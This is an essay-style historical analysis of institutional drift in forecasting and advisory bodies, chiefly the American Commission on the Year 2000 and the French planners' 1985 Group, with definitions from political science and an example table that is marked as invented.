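# Institutional drift in standing AI forecasting and safety advisory bodies

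## What drift is and how to recognise it

Institutional drift is a gradual change in what an organisation does or values, without anyone openly deciding on it. The organisations here are standing bodies, which are panels, councils and institutes that look ahead and give advice, and whose founders intended them to outlast a single report. Governments and academies have kept such bodies since at least the 1960s. The newest ones forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) or advise governments on its safety.

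The best-known shift of this kind took place in the American Commission on the Year 2000. In an interview with Jonas Knatz for the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*, the historian Jenny Andersson describes how the commission at first treated the future as something to plan for, but came to want foresight mainly as a way to avoid changes its members found undesirable. Whether such a shift counts as drift depends on how it came about, and finding that out requires fairly exact terms and the right documents.

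### Who founds the bodies and what they produce

*The Future Landscape* (Andersson, 2008), a survey of who studies the future and for whom, found that most national governments have some body of this kind, which may be a state-financed institute, a security agency or a planning unit. The European Union and the OECD have their own sections, as do large companies such as IBM and Ericsson. Since the 1980s, consultancies have also sold studies of the future to public and private clients.

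Inside government, these bodies are usually close to ministers. The School of International Futures examined eight countries for the British government in *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021). It found a central unit in every country except the United States, where separate departments and agencies do the work. It found few such units in parliaments and even fewer in audit offices. The executive therefore commonly founds these bodies, funds them and is the main reader of their work. But it need not fill all these roles. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences set up the Commission on the Year 2000, and part of the money came from the Carnegie Corporation and the Corning Glass Works Foundation, as Rodriguez (2015) records in an exhibit from the Academy's archives.

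A body's mandate is the task that a founder, host or law formally gives it. Mandates tend to be broad. Britain's Government Office for Science, which advises the prime minister and cabinet, describes its mission in *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025) as putting scientific advice at the heart of decision making, and one of its teams promotes long-term thinking across the civil service. Almost any subject would fit that description, so a body with a similar mandate could spend one decade on new industries and the next on new dangers without any change to the mandate's wording.

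These bodies practise foresight, the organised study of possible futures to inform present decisions. Its products vary, which matters to anyone trying to infer a body's aims from its reports.

A forecast is a statement of what is likely to happen, with or without a probability. "The population will pass 70 million by 2035" is a forecast, and so is "there is a 60% chance that it will". Many forecasts come from models that project past trends forward. The analyst can vary an assumption, such as the growth rate of the economy, to get high, middle and low figures, but all three rest on one fixed view of how the system works. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the Government Office for Science's handbook for officials, says this makes such models less reliable over the longer term, as the world changes.

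A scenario is a detailed description of one possible future, not necessarily the most likely one. Scenarios normally come in sets. The British guide suggests choosing two large uncertainties, using them as the axes of a grid, and describing the world in each of the four corners. In its example, one axis runs from a Britain that leads in innovation to one that follows, and the other runs from open nations to closed ones. Officials then ask how a policy would fare in each world. None of the four is a prediction, so a gloomy scenario is not evidence that its writers expected a gloomy future.

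The Delphi method collects judgements, for forecasts or as material for scenarios, by questioning experts anonymously several times and showing them the group's answers between rounds. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires. After a round, the organisers work out the interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the answers. If that range for the date of some invention is 1985 to 2000, they show it to an expert who answered 2030 and invite him to defend his date or reconsider. They express the group's final opinion as a statistic, such as the median. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that in experiments at RAND, an American research organisation, answers usually converged markedly from round to round. This doesn't show that the answers were accurate, because experts can agree on a wrong date.

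People use "forecast" and "foresight" loosely. Andersson doubted that there was a real distinction between them in actual use, either as concepts or as methods. A report's label is therefore a poor guide to its contents.

### Planning aims and guarding aims

Bodies that study the future also make recommendations, and each recommendation has an aim. A planning aim is to bring about or prepare for an expected outcome, while a guarding aim is to prevent or limit a change judged undesirable. For example, a transport council might expect most cars to be electric in twenty years and advise the state to build charging points ahead of demand, which is a planning aim. The same council might advise a limit on out-of-town shopping because it fears that traffic will empty the old town centres, which is a guarding aim.

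Planning aims and guarding aims can both concern bad news. A health panel that advises hospitals to stock up on masks for a pandemic it expects has a planning aim. If the same panel advises a ban on a risky experiment so that the pandemic never starts, it has a guarding aim. Guarding is not suspect in itself, and the same methods serve both aims. Backcasting, for example, starts from a desired future and works out the steps that lead to it, while horizon scanning searches systematically for early signs of both threats and opportunities. The Government Office for Science warns people who run workshops against sliding into pictures of the future that are too utopian or too dystopian. A body normally has some aims of each kind, but a large change in their proportions calls for explanation.

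Scenarios need extra care because a description of a possible future can turn into a goal. In South Africa in 1991 and 1992, a group drawn from several parties developed the Mont Fleur scenarios, which described what might follow apartheid over the next ten years. One of them, the "flight of the flamingo", described sustainable policies, inclusive growth and democracy. The School of International Futures recounts that the group wanted this future and publicised it through newspapers. A scenario written as one of several possible futures had become a planning aim.

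### The narrower meaning in political science

Political scientists use the word "drift" in a stricter, technical sense. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, applied it to policies whose operation or effect changes although their structure hardly does, usually because their surroundings change. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, give the example of a minimum wage that lawmakers fix in dollars and never raise. As prices go up, the wage buys less each year, even though the law stays the same.

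Drift is one of four types of institutional change that Mahoney and Thelen (2010) describe in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*. They took the types from earlier work by Wolfgang Streeck and Thelen and sorted them by what happens to the rules.

| Type | What happens to the rules | Example in Mahoney and Thelen |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones, suddenly or slowly | Market institutions compete with state control in China and Cuba |
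| Layering | New rules join the old ones and alter how they work | A school system keeps its neighbourhood schools and adds vouchers |
| Drift | The rules stay fixed while circumstances change, so their effect changes | Electoral districts keep their boundaries while voters move to the cities |
| Conversion | The rules stay fixed, but people interpret them anew and put them to other uses | New leaders turn the YMCA from a religious mission towards general community work |

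Drift in this sense can be accidental, but much of it is deliberate. Hacker's example is a 1974 American law on employee benefits. A clause that few people noticed at the time exempted health plans from state regulation if the employer financed them directly. Companies rushed to set up such plans. After that they did not need new legislation; they only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which they did fairly easily.

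The theorists agree that drift is likely where opponents can block formal change, but they disagree about whether discretion makes it more or less likely. Hacker expects drift when a policy leaves the people who run it little discretion, because with more they would use the policy for new ends, which is called conversion. Mahoney and Thelen expect drift where discretion is high, because they think it requires a gap between the rules and their enforcement, which neglect can create. The difference matters for advisory panels because their members have a great deal of discretion, since they largely choose what to write about. On Hacker's account, a panel whose purpose changes while its mandate stays the same has more likely undergone conversion than drift.

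Strict drift can still happen to a panel. Suppose a ministry founds a committee to advise on "computers in government offices" when the ministry owns only one computer. Forty years later, the same words cover nearly everything the ministry does. The committee's scope has grown enormously without its founders or members doing anything to expand it.

Here, as in the opening sentence, "drift" has a wider sense than Hacker's and means any gradual change in what a body does or values that no one openly decided on. This includes the committee and its computers. It also includes conversion that happens quietly, as when members gradually come to read "prepare the country for 2000" as "protect the country from 2000". It excludes displacement if someone openly enacts the new rules, and it excludes any single act of layering. Drift in this wider sense is harder to find, because one has to show that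 no one openly decided on the change. For drift in Hacker's sense, one first checks whether the rules have changed, and rules are usually in print.

### Telling drift from redirection and learning

Two other kinds of change can look just like drift from outside. Redirection is a change of task that a government, host or funder openly orders. Learning is a change of aims in response to new evidence about the subject.

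A hypothetical panel begins by planning for nuclear power and, ten years later, mostly warns against it. If a minister asked the chair in the sixth year for a study of the dangers, the change is redirection. If a reactor failed that year and the members revised their estimates after studying the accident records, it is learning. If nobody requested the change or cited new evidence, and each report put only slightly more emphasis on the dangers than the one before, it is probably drift.

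The founding text gives the original aims, against which any change is measured. Later reports show that the aims changed and roughly when, but other documents are needed to explain why. An amended statute, a letter from a minister or a grant with a new condition attached points to redirection if it came before the change. Budgets can reveal redirection that was never put in words, as when a funder doubles the money for one programme and ends another. Minutes are the best evidence of learning, since they may record what the members read and what they argued about. They can also rule out drift by showing that the panel openly debated its aims and voted for new ones, even if nobody outside asked it to.

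Membership changes are harder to interpret. A government that replaces half a panel without changing its mandate may have redirected the panel without saying so, or may only have filled vacancies. It would help to know whether the members who stayed also changed their minds.

Learning is the easiest of the three to claim after the fact, because people can find some evidence for almost any change of aims. As a partial check, the evidence should come before the change and concern the same subject. A reactor accident can explain why a panel reconsidered its position on reactors, but not why it also began to oppose motorways.

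A change is classed as drift when a search finds no order, evidence or vote that explains it. Drift is therefore easy to find by mistake in a thin archive, because lost minutes look the same as a decision that nobody took. It is also possible to overlook drift. Streeck and Thelen, in their *Introduction* to the 2005 book *Beyond Continuity*, complained that scholars tended to understate change, or to treat all of it as small adjustments that kept existing systems going. Anyone who compares each report only with the one before it is likely to make the same mistake, and should also compare the first report with the last.

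### Counting aims: an invented example

One way to make that comparison is to list every aim in an early and a late report from the same body, mark each one as planning or guarding, and count them. This method is not an established measure of drift, and the numbers below are made up to show how it can mislead.

| | Early report: aims | of which guarding | Late report: aims | of which guarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
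| Economy | 16 | 2 (12.5%) | 8 | 1 (12.5%) |
| Security | 4 | 3 (75%) | 16 | 12 (75%) |
| Total | 20 | 5 (25%) | 24 | 13 (54%) |

The share of guarding aims rose from 25% to 54% because the late report has proportionally more security aims, not because the members grew more defensive on either subject. Security accounts for a fifth of the aims in the early report and two thirds in the late one. In both reports, three in four security aims are guarding aims, compared with one in eight economic aims.

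The overall share is the average of the two topics' rates, weighted by each topic's share of the aims. Neither rate changed, so none of the rise comes from a changed attitude within a topic. The whole rise equals the increase in security's share of the aims multiplied by the gap between the two rates: (0.667 − 0.20) × (0.75 − 0.125) = 0.292, or 29 percentage points.

Now suppose the late report had kept the early mix of 16 economic aims and 4 security aims, but 8 of the economic aims were guarding ones instead of 2. Guarding aims would then total 11 out of 20, or 55%. The headline figure would be almost the same, but all of the rise would come from a new attitude to the economy.

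A change of topics still needs explaining. The government may have ordered a study of security, a war may have given the members good reason to think about it, or the subject may have gradually taken up more of their time, without their noticing, because new members happened to know about it. Counting topics cannot show which of these happened, but the letters and minutes might.

How an aim is classified also depends on its wording. "Reach full employment" looks like a planning aim and "prevent mass unemployment" like a guarding one, though a minister might do the same things to achieve either. Two readers should therefore classify the aims separately, using a rule they fixed beforehand, and check how often they differ. With numbers this small, a single disagreement can change the conclusion. If the second reader classified just one of the three early guarding aims on security as a planning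 aim, the early rate on that topic would be 50% instead of 75%, and a panel that had only changed topics would seem to have hardened its views as well.

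## The American Commission on the Year 2000, 1964 to the mid-1970s

The idea for the commission came from Lawrence K. Frank, a social psychologist and retired foundation official. In January 1964 he wrote to Hudson Hoagland, president of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society in Massachusetts. Frank expected changes in work, politics and family life to unsettle Americans' morals and even their character. He argued that to stay free despite the resulting anxiety, the country had to attempt "renewing our traditional culture" and reorganise society by deliberate planning. The moment reminded him of the eighteenth century, when thinkers such as Adam Smith worked out the assumptions behind modern democracies and markets. He thought an Academy commission could start the same work for the next age by writing an "Agenda for the Year 2000".

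Hoagland's successor, the law professor Paul Freund, asked Daniel Bell to chair the commission. Bell was a Columbia University sociologist best known for *The End of Ideology* (1960), which argued that the old political creeds had worn out. In *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), a special issue of the Academy's journal *Daedalus*, he quoted Frank's memorandum but admitted that he did not fully share its hopes, because earlier projects had made him doubt that a commission could produce a philosophy. His more practical complaint was that the Kennedy and Johnson administrations had "discovered" poverty, poor schools and air pollution as if nobody had seen them coming, and then wanted to solve them at once. Bell wanted a body that would spot such problems early and offer alternative ways to deal with them.

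The Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation, funded the commission's start. The first full meeting brought 27 people to the Academy from 22 to 24 October 1965 and deliberately had no fixed agenda. Alan Pifer, Carnegie's president by 1967, sat in. Afterwards Bell sent out questions in five areas, from the structure of government to the life cycle of the individual, and told authors to "think wild" if they had to. Members and outside colleagues wrote roughly sixty papers for the second full meeting, in February 1966. The 1967 volume contained a selection of these papers and edited transcripts of both meetings. Stephen Graubard, the journal's editor, warned in his preface that the members had not sought consensus and would not speak with a single voice.

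By then the commission had 38 members, all men. They included the biologist Ernst Mayr, the economist Wassily Leontief, the New Testament scholar Krister Stendahl, the editor-in-chief of Time Inc., and Herman Kahn, who had analysed nuclear war for RAND. At least five held federal posts, two of them as under secretaries. Andersson's *The Future of the World* (2018) also lists the anthropologist Margaret Mead and the editor Irving Kristol as members. Neither is on the 1967 list, though Mead wrote a paper. Andersson worked from an archival list that mixes people who had accepted with people the Academy had only approached, which probably explains the difference.

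A reviewer for The New York Review of Books complained in September 1968 that there were no artists, politicians or students on the Commission. The reviewer also cited an observation by one member, the political scientist Fred Charles Iklé, that its agenda looked much like the Great Society, President Johnson's programme of welfare and anti-poverty measures. Another member, Donald Schon, thought the overlap with government might be the most useful thing about the Commission. Robert Wood, who studied cities at MIT, had left to become Under Secretary of Housing and Urban Development. Schon told the February meeting that what Wood took with him from the discussions would matter more than any future paper.

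### What Bell meant by planning

In a 1964 essay that Andersson quotes at length, Bell argued that the main job of planners was to predict the possible consequences of a decision, bring out the values behind it, and make people aware of its costs. Planning in the early 1960s usually meant instead choosing the best means to reach a given target.

Bell gave cities as one example. He estimated that rebuilding one took about thirty-five years, so roads laid out in 1967 would still constrain people in 2000, just as nineteenth-century street grids had shaped twentieth-century cities. Congress had no capital budget and set no money aside for such long commitments. A planner of Bell's kind would describe the city that each road plan was likely to produce while there was still time to choose a different plan.

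The Commission was therefore interested in "alternative futures". Kahn and his colleagues at the Hudson Institute, a research organisation he directed, wrote a set of papers on possible worlds. They extended trends in population, output and literacy under different assumptions, and sketched several ways in which the great powers might line up. Bell paired these with papers by Iklé, Leontief, Schon and the sociologist Wilbert Moore on the limits of forecasting. Bell had little patience for gadgets. In his introduction he quoted a prediction, made at a cosmetics-industry lunch, that the chic woman of 2000 might have live butterflies fluttering around her hair. He thought social change came more often from the spread of things that a few people already had than from new inventions. For example, the share of young Americans going to college rose from 14% in 1939 to 42% in 1965, and the change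 of scale created new problems.

Members of the Commission argued face to face and under their own names, unlike participants in a Delphi exercise, although Andersson writes that Bell saw the whole Commission as a large one. Bell valued the discussion itself, including the digressions. One member, the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, had noticed a weakness in RAND's big Delphi study: the panels on non-technical subjects mostly predicted a little more of whatever had just been happening.

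There was a harder problem underneath. Bell believed that the United States was becoming a "communal society", in which people bought less for themselves and decided more together, through government, about schools, medical care and the environment. But people want different things, and there may be no consistent way to add up their wishes. Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener illustrated this in their own book with three citizens called Bill, Tom and Hank. Suppose the three can afford one new programme and rank the candidates like this:

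| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | Housing | Schools | Hospitals |
| Tom | Schools | Hospitals | Housing |
| Hank | Hospitals | Housing | Schools |

Two of the three prefer housing to schools, two prefer schools to hospitals, and two prefer hospitals to housing, so the majority's preferences form a circle. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet three modest conditions: it follows any preference that everyone shares, ranks each pair of options only by how people rank that pair, and makes nobody a dictator.

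Bell's answer was social forecasting, which he developed most fully in *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973). Forecasters would track the main trends in society with regular statistics, or social indicators, to foresee the "decision points" where the claims of different groups would conflict. Experts would then set out the likely results and costs of each option so that the choice could become "rational".

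Better forecasts can sometimes break the circle. If Bill learns that the new houses would stand empty because the jobs are leaving town, he may change his ranking. But if all three agree on every consequence and care about different things, better forecasts will not help them, and someone still has to say which choice counts as rational. Andersson concludes that Bell gave this task to experts, and points to colleagues who went further. Zbigniew Brzezinski, for example, suggested that a computing agency outside the legislature should weigh the claims of interest groups. Marcus Raskin, a critic on the left, made the harsher charge that Bell and his colleagues expected their own class of advisers to share power with the capitalists and the military.

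Howard Brick, a historian who has written extensively on Bell, disagrees. He argues, as Andersson also reports, that Bell regarded all such decisions as moral ones that no technique could settle. A story Bell told at the February 1966 meeting, printed in Daedalus, supports Brick's reading. Bell had served on a national commission on automation, which calculated that American productivity had grown by 2.4% a year from 1909 to 1947 and by about 3.4% a year since. The union people called this a substantial increase, the industry people said it was not very great, and the academics called it moderate. Bell doubted that even a logician could have made them agree on the adjective. He would not have told this story about his own commission if he believed that numbers settle arguments, though he may still have hoped for more from them than they can give.

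The New York reviewer objected instead that the members wanted both to observe the future like astronomers and to change it, and that people who are working for a result are poor judges of whether it will happen. Iklé had argued nearly the reverse, that in a certain sense nobody can make predictions about society without having goals in mind. The Commission never separated forecasting the future from trying to change it, so its forecasts are also a record of what its members hoped for and feared.

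### What the members feared before 1968

Karl Deutsch, a political scientist at Yale, gave the first meeting a mostly cheerful survey of the next thirty-five years. According to the transcript in Daedalus, he expected the computer to triumph as the railway had, world income to quadruple, and rich countries to give perhaps a tenth of their income to poor ones. He thought organised preparation for all-out war might disappear, but he saw the "socialization of adolescence" as the main social and psychological problem ahead. He also guessed that criminal justice would begin to merge with mental health care and to use new research on psychoactive drugs.

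Leonard Duhl, a psychiatrist in government service, was uneasy with this kind of talk. He told the same meeting that more and more people were demanding a say in their future, and that they might overturn all the predictions because they would rather have what they wanted than what scientists and technologists wanted for them. He proposed finding ways to involve them in the decisions. When Bell summed up both meetings in June 1966, he credited Duhl with raising the problem of irrational forces in society and listed "the outlets for irrationality" among further questions. He also asked how to extend participation and protect privacy.

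Several papers dealt with young people and the control of behaviour. The psychoanalyst Erik Erikson wrote a memorandum on youth, and the psychiatrist Gardner Quarton wrote about deliberate efforts to control behaviour and modify personality. Andersson told Knatz that proposals within the Commission included a drug "treatment" for the Beatniks, the bohemian young people of the 1950s and early 1960s. But the working party that Quarton co-chaired from 1967 planned to study how the professions and public agencies could control such drugs, and what might happen if they leaked out of the laboratories.

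The Commission's thinking on values was not simply traditional either. In *Value-Considerations in Public Policy Issues of the Year 2000*, a fourteen-page RAND paper, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher (1967) analysed the Commission's list of "Values and Rights". He found that it stressed social values and virtues of ability but left out the traditional virtues of character, an unlikely omission for a group trying to restore the old morality. Rescher himself, however, worried mainly about preserving values. He thought that the institutions that used to teach them were in decline and that nobody knew how to pass on the values that were good for society, least of all to young people who had grown cynical watching adults ignore their own principles.

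Race came up throughout. According to Andersson, members discussed at length a draft of Daniel Patrick Moynihan's 1965 report on Black families. Bell used it to argue for foresight. He thought the government could have foreseen decades earlier that many Black men would end up in the cities without work, because sharecropping had been disappearing since the 1930s. In a more lurid scenario in their book, Kahn and Wiener asked whether Black Americans would adapt to affluence or take up guerrilla warfare.

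In the winter of 1966–67 the Commission divided its further work among five working parties. Bell then noticed that the Commission had said very little about particular technologies, and after a one-day conference in December it added three more parties. Their plans, published in Daedalus in summer 1967, consist mainly of questions, so they cannot be counted as firm aims. A reader can still identify something each party hoped to prepare for or build and something it wanted to prevent or contain.

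| Working party | Chair | To prepare for or build | To prevent or contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values and Rights | Fred Charles Iklé | Organisations that give educated staff more autonomy | Loss of privacy; crowding and overload |
| Life Cycle of the Individual | Leonard Duhl | People ready for a changing world | Growing irrationality outside work |
| International System | Stanley Hoffmann | International bodies with real authority | Violent conflict; the spread of weapons of mass destruction |
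| Structure of Government | Harvey Perloff | New regional governments | Violent assaults on the centre of government |
| Intellectual Institutions | Stephen Graubard | A new kind of city with its own intellectual life | A split between "apocalyptic" and "technocratic" intellectuals |
| Science and Society | Harvey Brooks | Opportunities in new technology | Side effects that outweigh the benefits |
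| Social Impact of the Computer | Robert Fano | Decentralised work and better privacy | New problems of identity and the use of freedom |
| Biomedical Sciences and Technology | Bernard Davis and Gardner Quarton | Medical advances within reach | Technologies that escape control |

Every row has an entry in both columns, a year before the upheavals of 1968.

### Shock, quarrels and an unclear ending

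In Andersson's account, the rise of the Black Power movement and the protests against the Vietnam War destroyed the hope that social scientists could help the country agree on its priorities. The 1968 student revolt at Columbia, where Bell taught, bewildered him. The commission's members, who had set out to find a common future for the nation, now speculated about various kinds of unfolding crisis. Planners in Paris who were studying the year 1985 went through a similar change between their two reports.

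*Toward the Year 2000* (Bell, 1968), the book edition of the 1967 volume, contained one new essay, "Violence", by the political scientist James Q. Wilson. Bell may have added it only to fill a gap, rather than in response to the shock of the times, since he had already written in 1967 that the group had neglected the subject.

The commission's members reacted differently to the same events. Moynihan and Bell moved towards what people later called neoconservatism, although Bell refused the label. Mead, who had studied foreign societies for the American government in wartime, concluded that the young now lived in a future their elders could not imagine, and by 1971 she was calling for a new anthropology of the coming generations. Duhl, whom Bell had relied on to bring in voices from the New Left, the radical student and anti-war movement, lost patience with him. Notes from a 1970 seminar that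 Andersson found in the archive include the remark "The spirit of the fifties is being expressed by Bell", followed by a comparison with a rigid superego that projects its repressed qualities onto someone else. Bell was changing his mind too, and that year he told a seminar on futurology that the end-of-ideology thesis, which had made his name, was false.

How the Commission ended is hard to establish. In one chapter, Andersson writes both that it never produced a final report and that it published one in 1974, the year she says it was dismantled. She cites the 1974 report by page number, so some such document evidently exists. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' archive exhibit, which Rodriguez compiled, covers 1964 to 1971. *Commission on the Year 2000*, the Academy's page about the project, lists only two publications, the 1967 volume and *The Future of the U.S. Government*, a 1971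 collection that Perloff edited.

Kirkus Reviews called the 1971 book, *The Future of the United States Government*, "a first series of final reports". That fits the arrangement of 1967, when Graubard expected each working party to submit its findings to the whole Commission and Bell thought the new phase would take a year or two. Most likely, the final reports were to come out party by party, and the Academy published only the one on government as a book. The Commission seems to have stopped regular work around 1971 and formally ended in 1974. It is unclear what the 1974 document was, but the Academy does not present it as the Commission's conclusion. In effect, the Commission produced no final report in the sense of a closing statement that its members had agreed on.

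In his 1976 paper "The Next Twenty Five Years", Bell lamented that the public had rejected social science and that rationality was eroding even among social scientists.

### Was the guarding aim new?

Andersson argues in *Planning the American Future* (2021), an article in the *Journal of the History of Ideas*, and in the interview with Knatz that the Commission turned from planning to guarding. She attributes the turn to the members' assumptions. Many of them were Cold War liberals who believed that a certain kind of rationality and individual freedom belonged together, and who saw themselves as custodians of an ideal America that combined the two. When students, Black activists and other social scientists questioned that connection, these members could not treat the challenge as just another possible future and saw it as a breakdown. Andersson adds that Bell came to see forecasting as a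 way to restrain the welfare state, because a government that could see the long-term effects of its programmes would promise less.

Much of this is convincing as an account of Bell. He kept asking for foresight, but his purpose for it became more defensive, and the 1976 paper is far gloomier than anything he published in 1967. It is less clear that he or the Commission acquired a new aim.

Frank's memorandum is the obvious difficulty for the view that one aim replaced another. In January 1964, before the commission existed, he wanted to renew traditional culture, and to do it by planning. He combined in one sentence the aim that supposedly came first and the aim that supposedly replaced it. He also called for a new political philosophy, so by renewal he can't have meant only preservation. But he was plainly afraid of what would happen to the American character if nobody acted.

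In her account of 1968 and its aftermath, Andersson quotes a report by Frank's working group that describes the "esoteric language and dress, the erratic and often bizarre behaviour" of the "New Generation". It is the most hostile passage about young people that she cites from the Commission's papers. Her own footnote dates the draft to 1967, so the student revolt of the following year cannot have caused it.

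Bell partly anticipated the unrest of the late 1960s. In his introduction to the 1967 issue of Daedalus, he described American culture as increasingly "hedonistic, permissive, expressive, distrustful of authority". He thought that the conflict between this culture and a society organised around expertise might become a great rupture, "especially in the universities". Students occupied buildings at Columbia a year later. He also expected the America of 2000 to be more fragile and more prone to "polarization along many different lines". Looking back at the volume in *Robert Fulford's column about Daniel Bell's Toward the Year 2000*, the Canadian columnist Robert Fulford (1999) wrote that its contributors could not imagine how polarised politics would become. That is unfair to Bell, though Fulford was right that they had missed the new wave of feminism and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

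In 1967 the working party on science and society wrote that the scientific community might become "a much more conservative force in society". It meant that scientists, who used to assume that new technology was good, were beginning to see that its side effects could outweigh its benefits, and so might become more cautious about change. The passage shows that members were thinking about preventing harm, but not whether they wanted to protect an older America from its students. It is therefore weaker evidence about the Commission's own turn than the phrase suggests when read in isolation.

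Andersson also overstates the alarm in the early discussions at one point. She writes that the proceedings opened with the "shocking observation" that governments in the non-communist world already distributed more than half of national income. In the printed transcript of the first session, Deutsch raises the subject. He puts the public sector at roughly 30% of the economy in the advanced countries and forecasts a rise to between 40% and 50% by the end of the century, with government perhaps distributing half of the national income. He was not shocked by this, and thought that people who were getting richer would fight less over taxes and wages.

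It is also unclear whether the whole commission shared this aim. Andersson relies heavily on what Bell, Moynihan and Kristol published elsewhere, above all in *The Public Interest*, which Bell and Kristol edited. Those articles are better evidence of what a circle of friends thought than of what the 38 men on the commission thought, since the members had agreed not to look for consensus. Duhl had argued since the first meeting that experts should share decisions with the people affected, and he still held that view in 1970. The one later book that the Academy published, a 1971 collection, does not suggest that the commission was on the defensive. According to the Kirkus Reviews summary, most of the contributors foresaw more ideology and some spoke of suburban riots, but as a group they predicted pluralism, racial conciliation and more local participation in government. The reviewer complained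 that they were too comfortable with things as they were.

Bell had also given the Commission a rule that should have protected it against the kind of turn Andersson describes. At the February 1966 meeting, the biologist Matthew Meselson lost patience with all the analysis and said he wanted to do something about the problems. Bell agreed that the group should say what it wanted, but he warned against "premature closure", meaning settling too early on what the problem was. His example was a recent panic about a shortage of college teachers. Universities had worried for five years and felt they had to speed up their doctoral programmes. Then the economist Allan Cartter showed that the supply of teachers had been rising all along and that the government had collected the wrong data. Bell said this was one reason to study the year 2000 and not 1976, which another Academy group had chosen, because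 a distant date gave people time to find out that they were worried about the wrong thing.

The rule applies to fears as much as to hopes, and it isn't clear that the members followed it. Harold Orlans of the Brookings Institution told the same meeting that the group's picture of the year 2000 was largely a projection of the problems of the previous three months. If he was right, a commission was bound to discuss the Great Society in 1965 and riots in 1968, without anyone having decided to change its purpose.

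The guarding aim was therefore present from the start, in Frank's memorandum and in the worries about adolescents at the first meeting. The confidence that had balanced it faded in the late 1960s. In 1967 Bell listed the dangers of a fragile, polarised society but immediately added that they were no reason for despair, because the country had the wealth and political flexibility to deal with them. By 1976 he still saw the same dangers but had lost most of that confidence. Andersson is right to draw attention to this change, but it is smaller than a move from planning to guarding, and it is much better documented for Bell, the chairman, than for the other 37 members.

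## The French planners' two reports on 1985

French government planners published two reports on the year 1985, the first in 1964 and the second in 1972. In chapter 6 of *The Future of the World*, Andersson argues that by the second report the planners had come to treat foresight as a way to detect destructive changes in values. If so, they changed in much the same way as the American commission. But the student revolt and general strike of May 1968 came between the two reports, and so did a change of chairman.

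France had a central planning office, the Commissariat général du Plan, from January 1946 until 2006. For most of that time the office, usually known as the Plan, drew up an economic programme every four or five years, with commissions that included employers and trade unionists. Bernard Cazes, an official there from 1960 to 1996, explained in *L’utilisation des études à long terme dans la planification française* (Cazes 1974) why some of his colleagues wanted to look further ahead. A five-year plan makes up for the short view of a yearly budget, but it is still too short for decisions whose effects last more than five years.

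Pierre Massé, an engineer who headed the Plan from 1959 to 1966, made a more exact case in October 1961, when he wrote to the prime minister, Michel Debré, to propose a study of 1985. Guiader quotes the letter in *L'invention des groupes de prospective du Plan*. The planners of the Fourth Plan, which would end in 1965, had worked with a sketch of the economy in 1975, ten years later. Massé expected the Fifth Plan to end in 1969, so the same sketch would look only six years past it, which he argued was too little for judging large public works. The Plan's commissions had also noticed signs of deeper change, such as limits on water and raw materials and the growth of cities.

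### La prospective and the 1985 Group

The method, *la prospective*, came from Gaston Berger, a philosopher who ran French higher education in the 1950s. Polère's *La prospective* (2012) describes it as at first more an attitude than a technique, a habit of considering the distant consequences of decisions. According to Cazes, the planners took three ideas from Berger's circle. They refused to treat the future as just an extension of strong trends, looked for *faits porteurs d'avenir* (present facts that signal a break in a trend), and believed that a country could, to some extent, choose its future.

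Berger argued that change had become so fast that society needed a way to see dangers in time to avoid them, as Andersson (2012) recounts in *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World*.

Massé made the method more formal. *Gouverner le « long terme »* (Andersson and Prat, 2015) traces this formal version to game theory, where a strategy sets out what to do in each circumstance that may arise. A planner might, for example, buy the land for a motorway now but build the road only if traffic passes a certain level. Massé wanted the Plan to favour the good lines of possible development and eliminate the bad ones. The method was therefore meant to guard against bad developments as well as to plan, even before the Group began writing.

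The Group met twenty times between January 1963 and February 1964. Massé chose Pierre Guillaumat, a former armed forces minister, as chairman because he wanted a precise man to deal with vague subjects. *Group 1985*, an article by Cazes (1965) for the British weekly The Spectator, lists the other members, including three economists, a doctor, a trade unionist, an industrialist and Claude Gruson, the head of the national statistics institute. One of the economists, Jean Fourastié, was known for his faith in technical progress. Bertrand de Jouvenel, a political thinker who ran the Futuribles project on possible futures, was also a member.

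Most sessions began with a talk by an outsider. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss spoke about what stays constant in societies and was sceptical of the whole enterprise. Gruson asked whether he would at least check the Group's finished picture of French society for absurdities. Lévi-Strauss politely refused, saying that anthropologists looked backwards and planners forwards. De Jouvenel suggested inviting some people aged 25 to 35 to say how they saw the future. Jean Ripert, a senior planner, replied that it would be better to hear from the head of a polling institute. Guiader's list of the sessions includes no meeting with young people.

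### Réflexions pour 1985

The Group's report came out in the autumn of 1964. In its foreword, Massé described the Group's images of the future as a blend of the probable and the desirable. He said the task was less to guess at the probable than to prepare the way for the desirable, which is close to a definition of a planning aim.

The economic part rested on a projection by the statistics institute, which compared 1985 with 1960:

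| | 1985 as a multiple of 1960 | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 3.15 | 4.7% |
| Household consumption | 3 | 4.5% |
| Collective amenities and social benefits | 7 | 8.1% |

The yearly rates come from the 25th root of each multiple. Cazes concluded that France would have to find a way to pay for the third row, whatever anyone thought about the proper size of the public sector. The Group thought growth would still be a reasonable aim in twenty years, though it did not recommend growth for its own sake. It also asked for research into the social tensions that growth creates.

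The Group was hopeful about education. It wanted large-scale retraining for adults, and the planners imagined businesses, unions and universities running it together, so that people would no longer have to go through education, work and retirement in that order. The views expressed at the hearings were less hopeful. Gruson and Fourastié complained that the quality of teaching had fallen as the number of teachers rose, and proposed a state inspectorate for higher education.

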